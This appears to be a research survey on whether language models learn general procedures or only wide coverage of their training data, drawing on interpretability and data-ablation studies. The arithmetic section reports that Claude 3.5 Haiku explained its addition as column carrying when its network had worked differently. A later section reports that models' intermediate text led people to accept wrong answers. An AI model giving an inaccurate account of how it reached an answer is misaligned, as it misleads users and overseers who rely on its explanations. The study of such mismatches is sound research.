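Another way to look for procedures is to examine the numbers inside a network while it runs. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal vectors as input, and the probes could identify what was on each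 square.

A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it did, the researchers altered the vectors to encode a different board, and Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. This is one of the clearest cases of a model recovering the process that produced a text.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test. If a model's knowledge of Othello is organised around boards, it should easily learn new facts about boards. They randomly assigned each board a 0 or a 1, trained Othello models a little further on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that lead to the same board got the same label. Their transformer scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, while the same kind of network with no Othello training scored 0.708. The trained transformer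 was clearly worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the whole board, the boards often had errors, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This is unsurprising given the loss, because predicting a legal move requires only the distinctions that affect which moves are legal now. A transformer can also look back at all the previous moves at every turn, so it doesn't need to keep a complete board between turns. These findings are consistent with Li's result, because information about the board can guide a model's moves without being the basis on which it learns something new.

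The same group trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. On one sample of solar systems, the best fit to the transformer's outputs was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Each of the other samples gave a different formula.

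Kepler predicted orbits from their shape long before Newton explained them, so good predictions did not guarantee that a model had learned Newton's law. But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to Vafa and colleagues' set-up, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Neighbouring positions therefore started out as unrelated symbols, and after training the network still located them only roughly. Without accurate distances, it couldn't compute gravitational force, which depends on distance.

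Liu and colleagues gave the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up. It then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, its internal vectors represented forces instead. Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time step Δt is small, because

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

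where r is now the planet's position and a is the acceleration due to gravity. With a long stretch of orbit to work from, the transformer could simply continue the curve. The same orbits thus led to Kepler's method or Newton's, depending on how much of the past the learner could see.

Research on street maps has undergone a similar correction. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. The models could plan routes but made errors when given detours, and the street map implied by their outputs looked little like the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the inside of one of these models, which was trained on random walks through the streets. The model contained a highly accurate map of the intersections and the streets between them, and altering its internal vectors confirmed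 that it used this map to navigate. The errors may therefore come from the mechanisms that track the model's position on the map.

The number of layers seems to matter here as well. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes large gains on the taxi task from using 48 layers instead of the 12 in the original study's smaller model, and almost none from making the layers wider. Each layer is one more step of computation, and keeping track of a position over many turns takes many steps.

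### Arithmetic by many small rules

Othello-GPT and the taxi models each learned from a single kind of sequence. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) instead studied four general language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, as they answered prompts such as "226 - 68 =" with no chain of thought. To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced one component's activity on the original prompt with its activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17. If the original answer became less likely, they counted the component as important.

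In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, about 200 *neurons* per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough to get most answers right. (A neuron here is a number inside the network that is high for some inputs and low for others.) Most of the important neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of answers in that range. Others depended on properties such as whether the first number was even. No single rule picks out 158, but the small increases in probability add up. A rule for results from 150 to 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178, and another rule can separate those.

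Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule that a person would recognise. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant sums by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop was only partial because several rules apply to each sum. Switching off neurons from many of the rules relevant to a sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons. In a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, the rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method.

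This is evidence that the models neither recall stored answers nor use the column method taught at school. But these models could hardly have used that method, because they process a number like 226 as one token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with a token for each digit might work differently. They also chose the categories of rule by looking at the neurons, so they could have missed patterns that people wouldn't recognize.

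In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the sum ends in 5, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition that way in writing, which makes the explanation a likely continuation of the question, but it doesn't describe well what happened in the network. The researchers also found that the network reuses the part that handles a 6 and a 9 when the text doesn't look like arithmetic, for instance to work out a journal's year from its volume number.

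### Symbols inside vectors

A Yale-led team has found more order in tasks where arrangement matters. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the idea that networks combine each item with its position before they add. In their terms, each *filler* f (such as "cats") goes with a *role* r (such as subject), and the vector for the whole is

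E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b fit the result to the size and shape of the network's own vectors.

McCoy and colleagues adjusted this formula to match a network's internal vectors as closely as possible. Then they replaced the vectors with the formula's output and ran the rest of the network. They ran the full test on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical rewriting. With the best choice of roles, accuracy fell by no more than 2.36 percentage points on any task.

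They could also edit one part of a representation at a time. Given -2 + 3 * -4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change the model's answer from -14 to -34. When they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model continued as if its input had been the altered sentence. Over 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time.

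Klein argues that transformers hold information only as lists. When McCoy and colleagues examined what seven language models store at the full stop after a sentence, word order fitted the vectors much better than grammatical position did, which is consistent with his argument. But when GPT-OSS performed grammatical tasks, edits that followed the structure of the sentence worked, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. The format seems to depend on the part of the network and the task.

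To check that the formula captured a system and not a list of memorised pairs, the researchers fitted it with some combinations left out, such as those with a particular word as the subject. The formula worked well on the missing combinations in every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The exception could be noise, or it could arise because arithmetic relies on a set of separate rules.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that language models come close to being symbol systems but are not quite symbol systems. They acknowledge that their formula describes how a network holds information but not the steps that produce or use it. They also had to propose the roles themselves, and their sentences and programs came from fixed patterns. An orderly format does not guarantee general skill either. In earlier experiments, networks whose training data included "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes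 when it was an object, possibly because a network develops orderly vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

### When a bundle of rules is a procedure

Most people think of a procedure as something like column addition, which has a few explicit steps and works on numbers of any length. Nothing in Nikankin's results looks like that, but a mechanism made of shortcuts can still be exact. Claude adds using one path that estimates the sum and another that finds its last digit. If the estimate is never off by more than 4, only one number in that range has the right last digit, so the two paths together always give the correct answer. It seems reasonable to call this a method of addition, even though neither path is one by itself. Its main weakness is that it doesn't extend well to long numbers. For 20-digit numbers, an estimate accurate to within 4 is nearly as hard to get as the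 answer itself.

It is therefore more useful to ask what range of inputs a mechanism handles and what other tasks can use it than whether it looks like an algorithm. A table of stored sums covers only those sums, while a bundle of rules also covers new sums within the range where training shaped the rules. Reuse is also a matter of degree. In Nikankin's study, about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were important for that operation only, which suggests that the operations share many neurons but are far from sharing a single mechanism. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) proposes a related standard, reserving the word "emergence" for cases where success at a task comes with new, coarser internal representations. McCoy's roles are a good candidate by this standard, and a stronger one than thousands of neurons with overlapping rules for numbers under 1,000.

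A mechanism that works only on a narrow range of inputs can still be one step in a procedure that works on a much wider range. A model that writes out a column addition needs only to add single digits correctly and keep track of its place, so a modest set of rules may be enough, provided that the model actually uses the written steps to reach its answer. People are in a similar position. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that manipulating symbols isn't an innate human ability, and that people learn it with effort from external systems and come to internalise an approximation of them.

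By this standard, language models do have procedures, but most of the ones researchers have traced work only on a narrow range of problems. The methods for slopes did not carry over to equations, and what Othello models learned about legal moves was a poor basis for learning other things about the board. These findings are compatible with the coverage view. If training has supplied many narrow rules that together cover nearly everything people ask, users will rarely ask for something outside them, and the model will seem more general than it is.

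## The view that wide coverage is mistaken for generality

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, uses an old job interview question to explain why it is so hard to tell memory from reasoning. Interviewers used to ask candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning the first time it was asked, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Candidates run out of time or interest when preparing, whereas a language model has in effect prepared for far more questions than any of them could, because its training text includes a large part of what people have put online.

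In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its replies. It would seem intelligent to anyone who talked to it, though it would do no reasoning. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations, and language models can't be plain lookup tables for the same reason. To be plausible, the coverage view must therefore claim that models can retrieve answers even when a question is only similar to something in the training text.

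### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati calls this *approximate retrieval*. A language model rebuilds a likely text token by token, rather than returning a stored record as a database does. It therefore can't guarantee an exact copy even of something it was trained on, and it naturally mixes sources. In his view, this mixing explains both the apparent creativity of models and their hallucinations.

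He also calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An *n-gram model* predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, traditionally by counting what followed them in the training text. By his reckoning, the model behind the original ChatGPT was roughly a 3001-gram model. The comparison is loose, because a model that only counts can't handle new contexts. His explanation must therefore depend mostly on what "approximate" means.

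On this view, a chain of thought matters only because it helps the model retrieve something useful. The training text includes a great deal of worked reasoning from textbooks, forums and, increasingly, other models. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever tends to come before a correct answer, usually without checking whether the steps are valid. When the model is given a new question, the intermediate tokens it writes make it more likely to continue with text that resembles the next step of a solution, and eventually with an answer. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati compared this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

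His group puts the idea more formally in a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026). Let T be the task, A some added text and M(x) the model's continuation of x. Then A is useful if

P(M(T + A) solves T) > P(M(T) solves T)

On this account, training teaches the model to produce a helpful A for each T. The inequality doesn't require A to be true or even readable. The group presents this as a speculative research direction, but it fits their finding that models can still do well after training on problems paired with reasoning text from other problems.

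Suppose someone asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. That combination may be rare in the training text, but "9:40 plus 2 hours is 11:40" and "11:40 plus 35 minutes is 12:15" resemble many sentences in it. If a model answers correctly with probability 0.3 when it answers directly, but gets each written step right with probability 0.95, writing the steps raises its chance of a correct answer to about 0.9. The procedure view can also explain this improvement, since on that view the model carries out each step. The two explanations predict different results only when the steps themselves are unlike the training text.

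### Edges that nobody can see

If models rely on approximate retrieval, they should succeed where the training data is dense and fail where it is sparse, even on easy problems. Users would have trouble telling the two cases apart, since the model writes equally fluently in both.

An experiment by Kambhampati's group shows such a failure. They trained a transformer on complicated mazes, together with step-by-step records of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, solving them. Then they gave it problems with no maze, where the start and the goal lay in open space. A* needs very little work to solve these, and someone who had learned to search for a route would find them easier than a maze. The transformer failed, and often wrote an extremely long search record, in many cases until it ran out of room.

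Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, on simple logic puzzles. It was nearly perfect on new puzzles from the program that had generated its training puzzles. When a different program generated puzzles from the same set of possible puzzles, its accuracy fell, almost to chance on the harder ones, even though a person could hardly have told the two batches apart. BERT had learned to use statistical clues, such as the fact that a conclusion is more likely to follow when a puzzle contains more rules.

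Both networks were trained on a single kind of problem, so the results show that this kind of failure happens but not how common it is in large models. In large models, the boundary also keeps moving. Kambhampati calls the limit on how many steps a model can follow its "inference horizon", and he thinks researchers at Apple exposed it in 2025 with puzzles on which accuracy collapsed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the collapse came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. Even if he is right, the improvement doesn't show that models have learned better procedures, because more examples would also move the boundary.

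### Skill and the acquisition of skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the coverage view a more general foundation. It distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and identifies intelligence with that efficiency. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet imagines a table that stores game situations with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well. More entries would fill the gaps between situations it had already covered, but wouldn't help it with anything of a different kind.

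His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top professionals. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet's full definition averages over many tasks and ways of learning them, but the contribution of each task is roughly

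skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Generalisation difficulty* is how far the solution to the test differs from one that would have been enough in practice. *Priors* are what the system already contains that is relevant to the task, and *experience* is the relevant new information that practice offers it. A slow learner can be offered the same information many times, so its experience can exceed 1. Here are two imaginary learners of a card game:

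| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 50 | 50,000 |
| Final skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Chollet's measure | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A benchmark that measures only final skill would rank them equal. But A would probably do much better at an unfamiliar card game after 50 rounds of practice.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal to define intelligence as efficient learning, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The distinction between wide coverage and generality is useful whether or not one accepts Chollet's definition.

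The distinction is harder to apply to language models. Pretraining looks very inefficient, since it uses trillions of tokens, while a ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words at most. But a trained model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which looks like very fast learning. Chollet's formula counts what the model gained in pretraining as priors, to the extent that it is relevant to the task. Whether the model learned quickly therefore depends on how much its weights already contained about the task, which is what the coverage view and the procedure view disagree about.

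A skill can also be general even if it took enormous practice to acquire. The small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied found an exact method of addition only after going through its training examples many times. Chollet's argument is a good reason not to infer learning ability from a high score, but it doesn't show that the skill behind the score is retrieval.

Chollet tried to test learning more directly with ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few small grids and applies it to another. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and shape. Success on puzzles like these can still be misleading. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

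### Why fluent text is persuasive

Fluent language and thought usually occur together, so people naturally take fluency as a sign of thought. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. It distinguishes *formal competence*, or getting the language right, from *functional competence*, or using it to do things in the world. A speaker who accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but rejects "a days" has formal competence. The speaker also needs functional competence to work out that five days from Thursday is Tuesday. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, memory for the situation and an understanding of other people.

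The distinction comes from brain research. Brain scans show that the areas that respond when people read or hear sentences don't respond when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or understand computer programs. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect.

Those patients show that thought can survive without language, but the worry about models is the reverse, that they might have language without thought. Semantic dementia is a closer parallel, because people with this disease can keep speaking while losing knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. Still, they developed both abilities before they lost one. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in the adult brain don't show that language and thought develop separately.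 The brain evidence is a reason to test the two abilities separately in a model, but we can't predict the result from it.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly mastered formal competence in English while their functional competence was patchy. Some of their examples, such as GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, are now badly out of date. They also observed that models learned grammar from predicting text but often improved at reasoning only when developers added training aimed at it, and this observation has held up better. One would expect this if developers were extending coverage one area at a time, though such training could also teach procedures.

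The words researchers use make the mistake easier. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of *wishful mnemonics*, where programmers name part of a program after an ability they have not yet shown it has. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands.

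Kambhampati and colleagues have the same complaint about the terms "reasoning traces" and "thinking". They single out the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, and argue that writing "aha" only adds one more token to the model's context. This seems to overlook that the network might have written "aha" because its internal vectors already indicated an error. But they are right that the word is poor evidence of this, because people write "aha" in the training text too. In one of the group's studies, people who saw a model's intermediate text, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answers.

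Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, explain how this appearance could arise in everyday answers. They discuss *abduction*, reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Suppose, for example, that a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model lists a weak battery and thickened oil as possible causes, then adds that "based on your description" the battery is most likely, although the user has described almost nothing. Mechanics and helpful friends often end explanations this way, so the phrase is a likely continuation whether or not the model has compared the two hypotheses. Floridi and colleagues invented this exchange as an illustration, so it can't show what happens inside a real model.

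### What a low-level description leaves open

Floridi and colleagues also argue from how models work, saying that a model samples from learned probabilities and so isn't performing abduction. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the *Redescription Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a system lacks a capacity merely because the system can be described in less abstract terms. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony, and a brain can reason even though it is a collection of firing neurons. To rule out reasoning in a model, a critic would have to show that nothing that predicts tokens could reason.

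Someone who says that a model is "just" predicting the next token is right about its training, but the word "just" may lead listeners to infer that the model stores only surface associations or can't cope with anything new. Those claims need separate evidence, and they are false of some networks. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained to predict the next token and learned to use information about the board. A training objective also doesn't determine the mechanism that meets it. Natural selection, for example, favoured reproduction and produced people who do algebra and use contraception.

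Kambhampati is only partly open to this criticism. He writes that nothing in how models are trained suggests "principled reasoning", which is close to the fallacy, but he also tests his claim. In one test, GPT-4's accuracy on planning problems collapsed when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions. The reply also shows only that a next-token predictor could reason, not that any existing model does. Millière and Buckner think that deciding whether one does requires evidence from inside trained models, because behaviour alone can't rule out something like Block's machine.

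McDermott's advice also applies to the sceptics' vocabulary. "Retrieval" suggests that the answer, or most of it, was already stored. But many people would say the network is applying a method if it finds a solved problem with the same structure, puts in the new numbers and computes the result. The more a new problem can differ from the solved one and still be answered by retrieval, the less Kambhampati and a defender of the procedure view disagree.

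### Measuring the distance to the training data

The most serious objection to the coverage view is that it can explain any result. Its defenders can say that a problem must have been close to the training data whenever a model succeeds, and far from it whenever the model fails. Floridi and colleagues nearly argue this way when they discuss GPT-4's high score on a set of visual analogies. They suggest that the training data may have contained descriptions of such puzzles, or that developers may have trained the model for them. Either could be true, but Floridi and colleagues don't measure how close the training data was to the puzzles.

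To test the view, someone has to define the distance between a problem and the training text before running the model. They also need to measure difficulty separately, for example by the number of steps in the shortest known solution. Otherwise a model might fail on distant problems merely because they are harder. The two views then make different predictions about two kinds of problem:

| | Easy to work out | Hard to work out |
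|---|---|---|
| Close to the training text | Both predict success | Coverage predicts success, procedure predicts more errors |
| Far from the training text | Coverage predicts failure, procedure predicts success | Both predict errors |

The problems without a maze are easy and far from the training text, and the transformer's failure on them favours the coverage view for that network. With many problems, a researcher could fit

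log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·d − c·k

where p is the model's chance of success, d is the distance and k is the number of steps. The coverage view predicts that b is large even after allowing for k. On the procedure view, b should be close to zero over the range of inputs that the procedure handles.

Choosing d is the hard part. The simplest choice is overlap in wording. *Infini-gram* (2024) extends n-gram models to a trillion tokens, which makes such comparisons practical on a large scale. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study in which most of GPT-2's sequences of five or more tokens were new. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but such novelty is easy to achieve, since most sentences that people write also contain new sequences. In 2022 a Google team searched its model's training text for the 100 competition problems on which the model did best and found none. But such searches miss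 paraphrases, as the K2 Team acknowledged of its own, and different problems with the same solution.

Distance between solutions would be a better measure. Chollet defines generalisation difficulty this way:

GD = H(S | S₀) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that solves the test problems well enough, and H(S) is its length. S₀ is the shortest program that solves the training problems perfectly, and H(S | S₀) is the length of the shortest program that turns S₀ into S. If S is 1,000 bits long and turning S₀ into S takes 50 bits, the difficulty is 0.05. If it takes 800 bits, the difficulty is 0.8. No algorithm can compute these shortest lengths in general. But experimenters who generate their own problems know which rules each solution uses, so they can count the rules, or combinations of rules, that never occurred in training.

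For ordinary text, researchers could label the methods used in a sample of documents and estimate how often each combination occurs. A stronger test would be to remove the documents nearest to a problem, retrain the model and see whether it still solves the problem. If removing only a few close examples made it fail, even though many documents teaching the separate methods remained, that would be good evidence for the coverage view. If it still succeeded, Kambhampati would have to say which more distant texts it had retrieved.

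Such tests are possible, though expensive, on open models such as Olmo 3, whose training text anyone can examine. When a closed model solves a famous problem, outsiders can search for an earlier solution, but they can't measure how close the training text came to a solution.

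## Must the training data be language?

A search of the training text can show that a model's answer resembles something in it, but not that the resemblance explains the answer. To find out what an ability depends on, researchers have changed the training data and checked whether the ability changed too. Some removed particular patterns from ordinary text, some corrupted program code in controlled ways, and others began training with data that contains no words. These experiments can help show whether the regularities that the language view relies on must come from language or can come from other sequences.

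### Learning from context and working in steps

The formula for the loss doesn't require a model to learn from its prompt. A model could lower its loss by storing facts in its weights, such as that Paris is in France. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, proposed that in-context learning comes partly from the uneven way in which words occur. Text is *bursty*, meaning that a word can be rare overall but frequent in the few documents that contain it. A minor politician's surname, for example, may appear a dozen times in one document and be missing from nearly all others. A model's weights hold little about such a name, so the best guide to what follows it is how the document used it earlier.

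They tested the idea on images, where they could control how often everything occurred. A small transformer saw eight handwritten characters, each followed by a number that served as its label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could always succeed by memorising labels. In the bursty sequences, though, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, and the model could look back and copy its label. (A second character also appeared three times, so picking the commonest label wasn't enough.)

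Then Chan and colleagues tested the model on two characters it had never seen, which they labelled 0 and 1 at random, with four examples of each in the prompt. Labels memorised in training don't help with this test, and guessing is right half the time. Models did better when more of their training sequences were bursty, and when the number of characters in training rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Giving a character several possible labels, with only one in use within any sequence, also helped. This is similar to how "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a document. All these changes make the context more useful, relative to memory, for predicting labels.

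The models that learned best from context were at first poor at remembering labels, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making some characters much commoner than others. They set the frequency of the character with rank r in proportion to

1 / r^α

With α = 0, all characters were equally common, and the model learned only from context. With α near 1, it remembered the common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in many languages follow the same pattern, a *Zipfian distribution*, with α close to 1. The match could be a coincidence of the set-up.

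These models were trained without any language, so a transformer can acquire in-context learning without it. But in-context learning does seem to need the right kind of network. Recurrent networks with as many weights, trained on the same data, failed to learn from context, which may be one reason earlier networks learned so much less from text.

Real text rarely contains neat lists of examples like those in a prompt. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for something looser that could do the same job. One medical passage contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, further on, "Infant mortality in 2013". The phrases follow roughly the same template, so the first works as an example for the second. Chen and colleagues call such a pair a *parallel structure*. To find these pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one step on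 earlier phrases and measured how much better it then predicted the last token of a later one:

strength = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

Here x is the last token of the later phrase, c is the rest of that phrase, and w and w′ are the weights before and after the step.

They then replaced x with a random token in the strongest pairs and continued GPT-2's training on the result. Its accuracy at learning nine simple tasks from examples, such as turning "fly" into "flew", fell by 51% relative to a model whose training continued on clean text. Replacing the same number of tokens at random places lowered accuracy by only 2%. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so the model was learning to use quite distant context.

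The 51% figure probably overstates how much of the ability comes from parallel structures. GPT-2 could already learn from prompts, and replacing a token that was predictable from the context with a random one trains the model to stop relying on context. A fairer test would train a new model on data without the parallel structures, which Chen and colleagues couldn't afford to do.

Text has another property that may explain why it helps to write out steps. People mostly write about things that belong together. Many documents name the capital of France and many describe the weather in Paris, but few go straight from "France's capital" to a type of climate. Prystawski and colleagues call this property *locality* in *Why think step by step?* (2023). If the climate C depends on the description A only through the city B, then

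p(C | A) = Σ p(C | B) p(B | A), summed over the possible cities B

The training text offers plenty of evidence for each factor on the right, but little direct evidence for the left side. By first writing that the capital of France is Paris, a model can use two connections it has learned well. Prystawski and colleagues found that intermediate steps help when the training data is local in this way. Their explanation fits both the procedure view and Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, but it doesn't explain how a model chooses a useful step. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to do this.

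### Code with parts of it broken

Several studies have found that training on code improves reasoning in tasks unrelated to programming. The influence study by Ruis and colleagues was less clear, since it found code over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to find out which features of code matter by damaging them separately. They collected 120,000 programming problems with solutions in ten languages, edited the solutions in various ways, and fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights on each version, for a total of 3,331 experiments. These edits come from a short Python program that processes a line of text:

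| Edit | Counted as | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all spaces and line breaks | structural | `result.append('.' + char.lower())` | `result.append('.'+char.lower())` |
| Rewrite as pseudocode | structural | `for char in input_string:` | `FOR EACH character` |
| Rename variables | semantic | `for char in input_string:` | `for var_4 in var_1:` |
| Swap in another program's comment | semantic | `# Process and print the result` | `// Queue for processing nodes` |

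Undamaged code helped, though less than the raw percentages suggest. Waheed and colleagues compared four settings across 14 models (code, prose, half code and half prose, and no further training). The two settings with code would give the best score half the time if the data made no difference. They gave it on 64% of the tasks in language and general knowledge and on 86% of those in mathematics and code understanding.

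Nearly all the edits lowered scores, and the structural ones did more harm than the semantic ones, especially in mathematics and programming. The labels are a little misleading, however, because renaming a variable doesn't affect what a program does, while removing the spaces and line breaks from Python can make it impossible to tell what the program does. For example, indenting the last line of the price-adding program discussed earlier changes its output, but without whitespace the two versions are identical. Pseudocode also counts as a structural edit, yet it often worked as well as real code, or better, for everything except writing code. The useful property therefore seems to be an explicit record, in almost any formal notation, of which step follows which and under what conditions. A numbered list of the same steps in English generally did worst.

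This reading also fits the finding that models trained on corrupted code often did nearly as well as models trained on the original. Some corrupted versions had comments about astrology or imaginary bugs, and another replaced the programming language's whole vocabulary with invented words. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the models exploited surface regularities. But most of these versions still contained the program's full logic, and a model already trained on a great deal of code could probably follow it, much as models could follow a legal passage with invented nouns.

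Every model in the study had finished pretraining before the experiments began, so the results show which code helps in further training, but not where the ability to reason first came from.

Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, studied how complex the code should be. They measured *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a program. A program with no branches scores 1, and each loop or "if" adds 1, so the price-adding program scores 3. They sorted programs into five levels, fine-tuned six models on 8,087 examples from each level or from a mixture of levels, and tested them on six reasoning benchmarks. They then repeated the experiment with programs sorted by length. In 83% of cases, training on at least one level alone beat training on the mixture.

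That figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because each comparison included five single levels and only one mixture. If all six datasets were equally good and the scores differed only by luck, the mixture would come first one time in six, and at least one single level would beat it the other 83% of the time.

The complexity at which each model did best is more informative. Twist and colleagues used two collections of code, one with many solutions to the same problems and one with solutions to different problems. Qwen models did best at a low level of the first collection and at the highest level of the second, but the average complexity was about 10 in both cases. Llama models tended to do worse as complexity rose, sometimes scoring lower than they did after training on prose, and Mistral did best with either the simplest or the most complex code. Each model may have a level of complexity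 that suits it, but the study gives no reason to expect a single level to suit all models.

### Automata, brackets and proofs before text

If explicit structure is what helps, the data might not have to resemble language or code. Several groups have tested this by training models on *procedural data* before ordinary pretraining. Simple algorithms generate this data, and it has no meaning in the usual sense.

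In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) made their sequences from moving patterns on a grid. In a *cellular automaton*, all the cells of a grid change at the same time by the same rule, which sets each cell's next state based only on its current state and those of its neighbours. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, every cell is either alive or dead. Lee and colleagues used a 12 by 12 grid in which each cell had ten possible states. Their rule was a small neural network with random weights, which took in a three by three block of cells and gave the next state of the middle one. They never trained this network and made a new one for each sequence.

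The researchers cut each grid into 36 squares of two by two cells. Each cell has ten possible states, so a square can form 10,000 patterns, and each pattern became a token. A sequence lists the tokens of about 50 grids in order. The first grid is random and can't be predicted. Each later grid is almost fully determined by the one before, but a model can predict it only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. Memorising old sequences helps little, because every sequence has a different rule. The researchers also dropped sequences that the compression program gzip could shrink to less than half their size, since these were too predictable.

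The models first trained on 164 million tokens of automata data, then on web text, mathematical pages or code. Models with up to 3 billion weights typically ended with perplexity 4% to 6% lower than models without the first stage, and they reached the same perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Perplexity was also about 5% lower than when the first stage used 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead. The gains in reasoning were mostly small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a 1.6-billion-weight model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, success within four attempts rose more, from 25.9% to 36.5%. On a programming test, the difference was not statistically significant.

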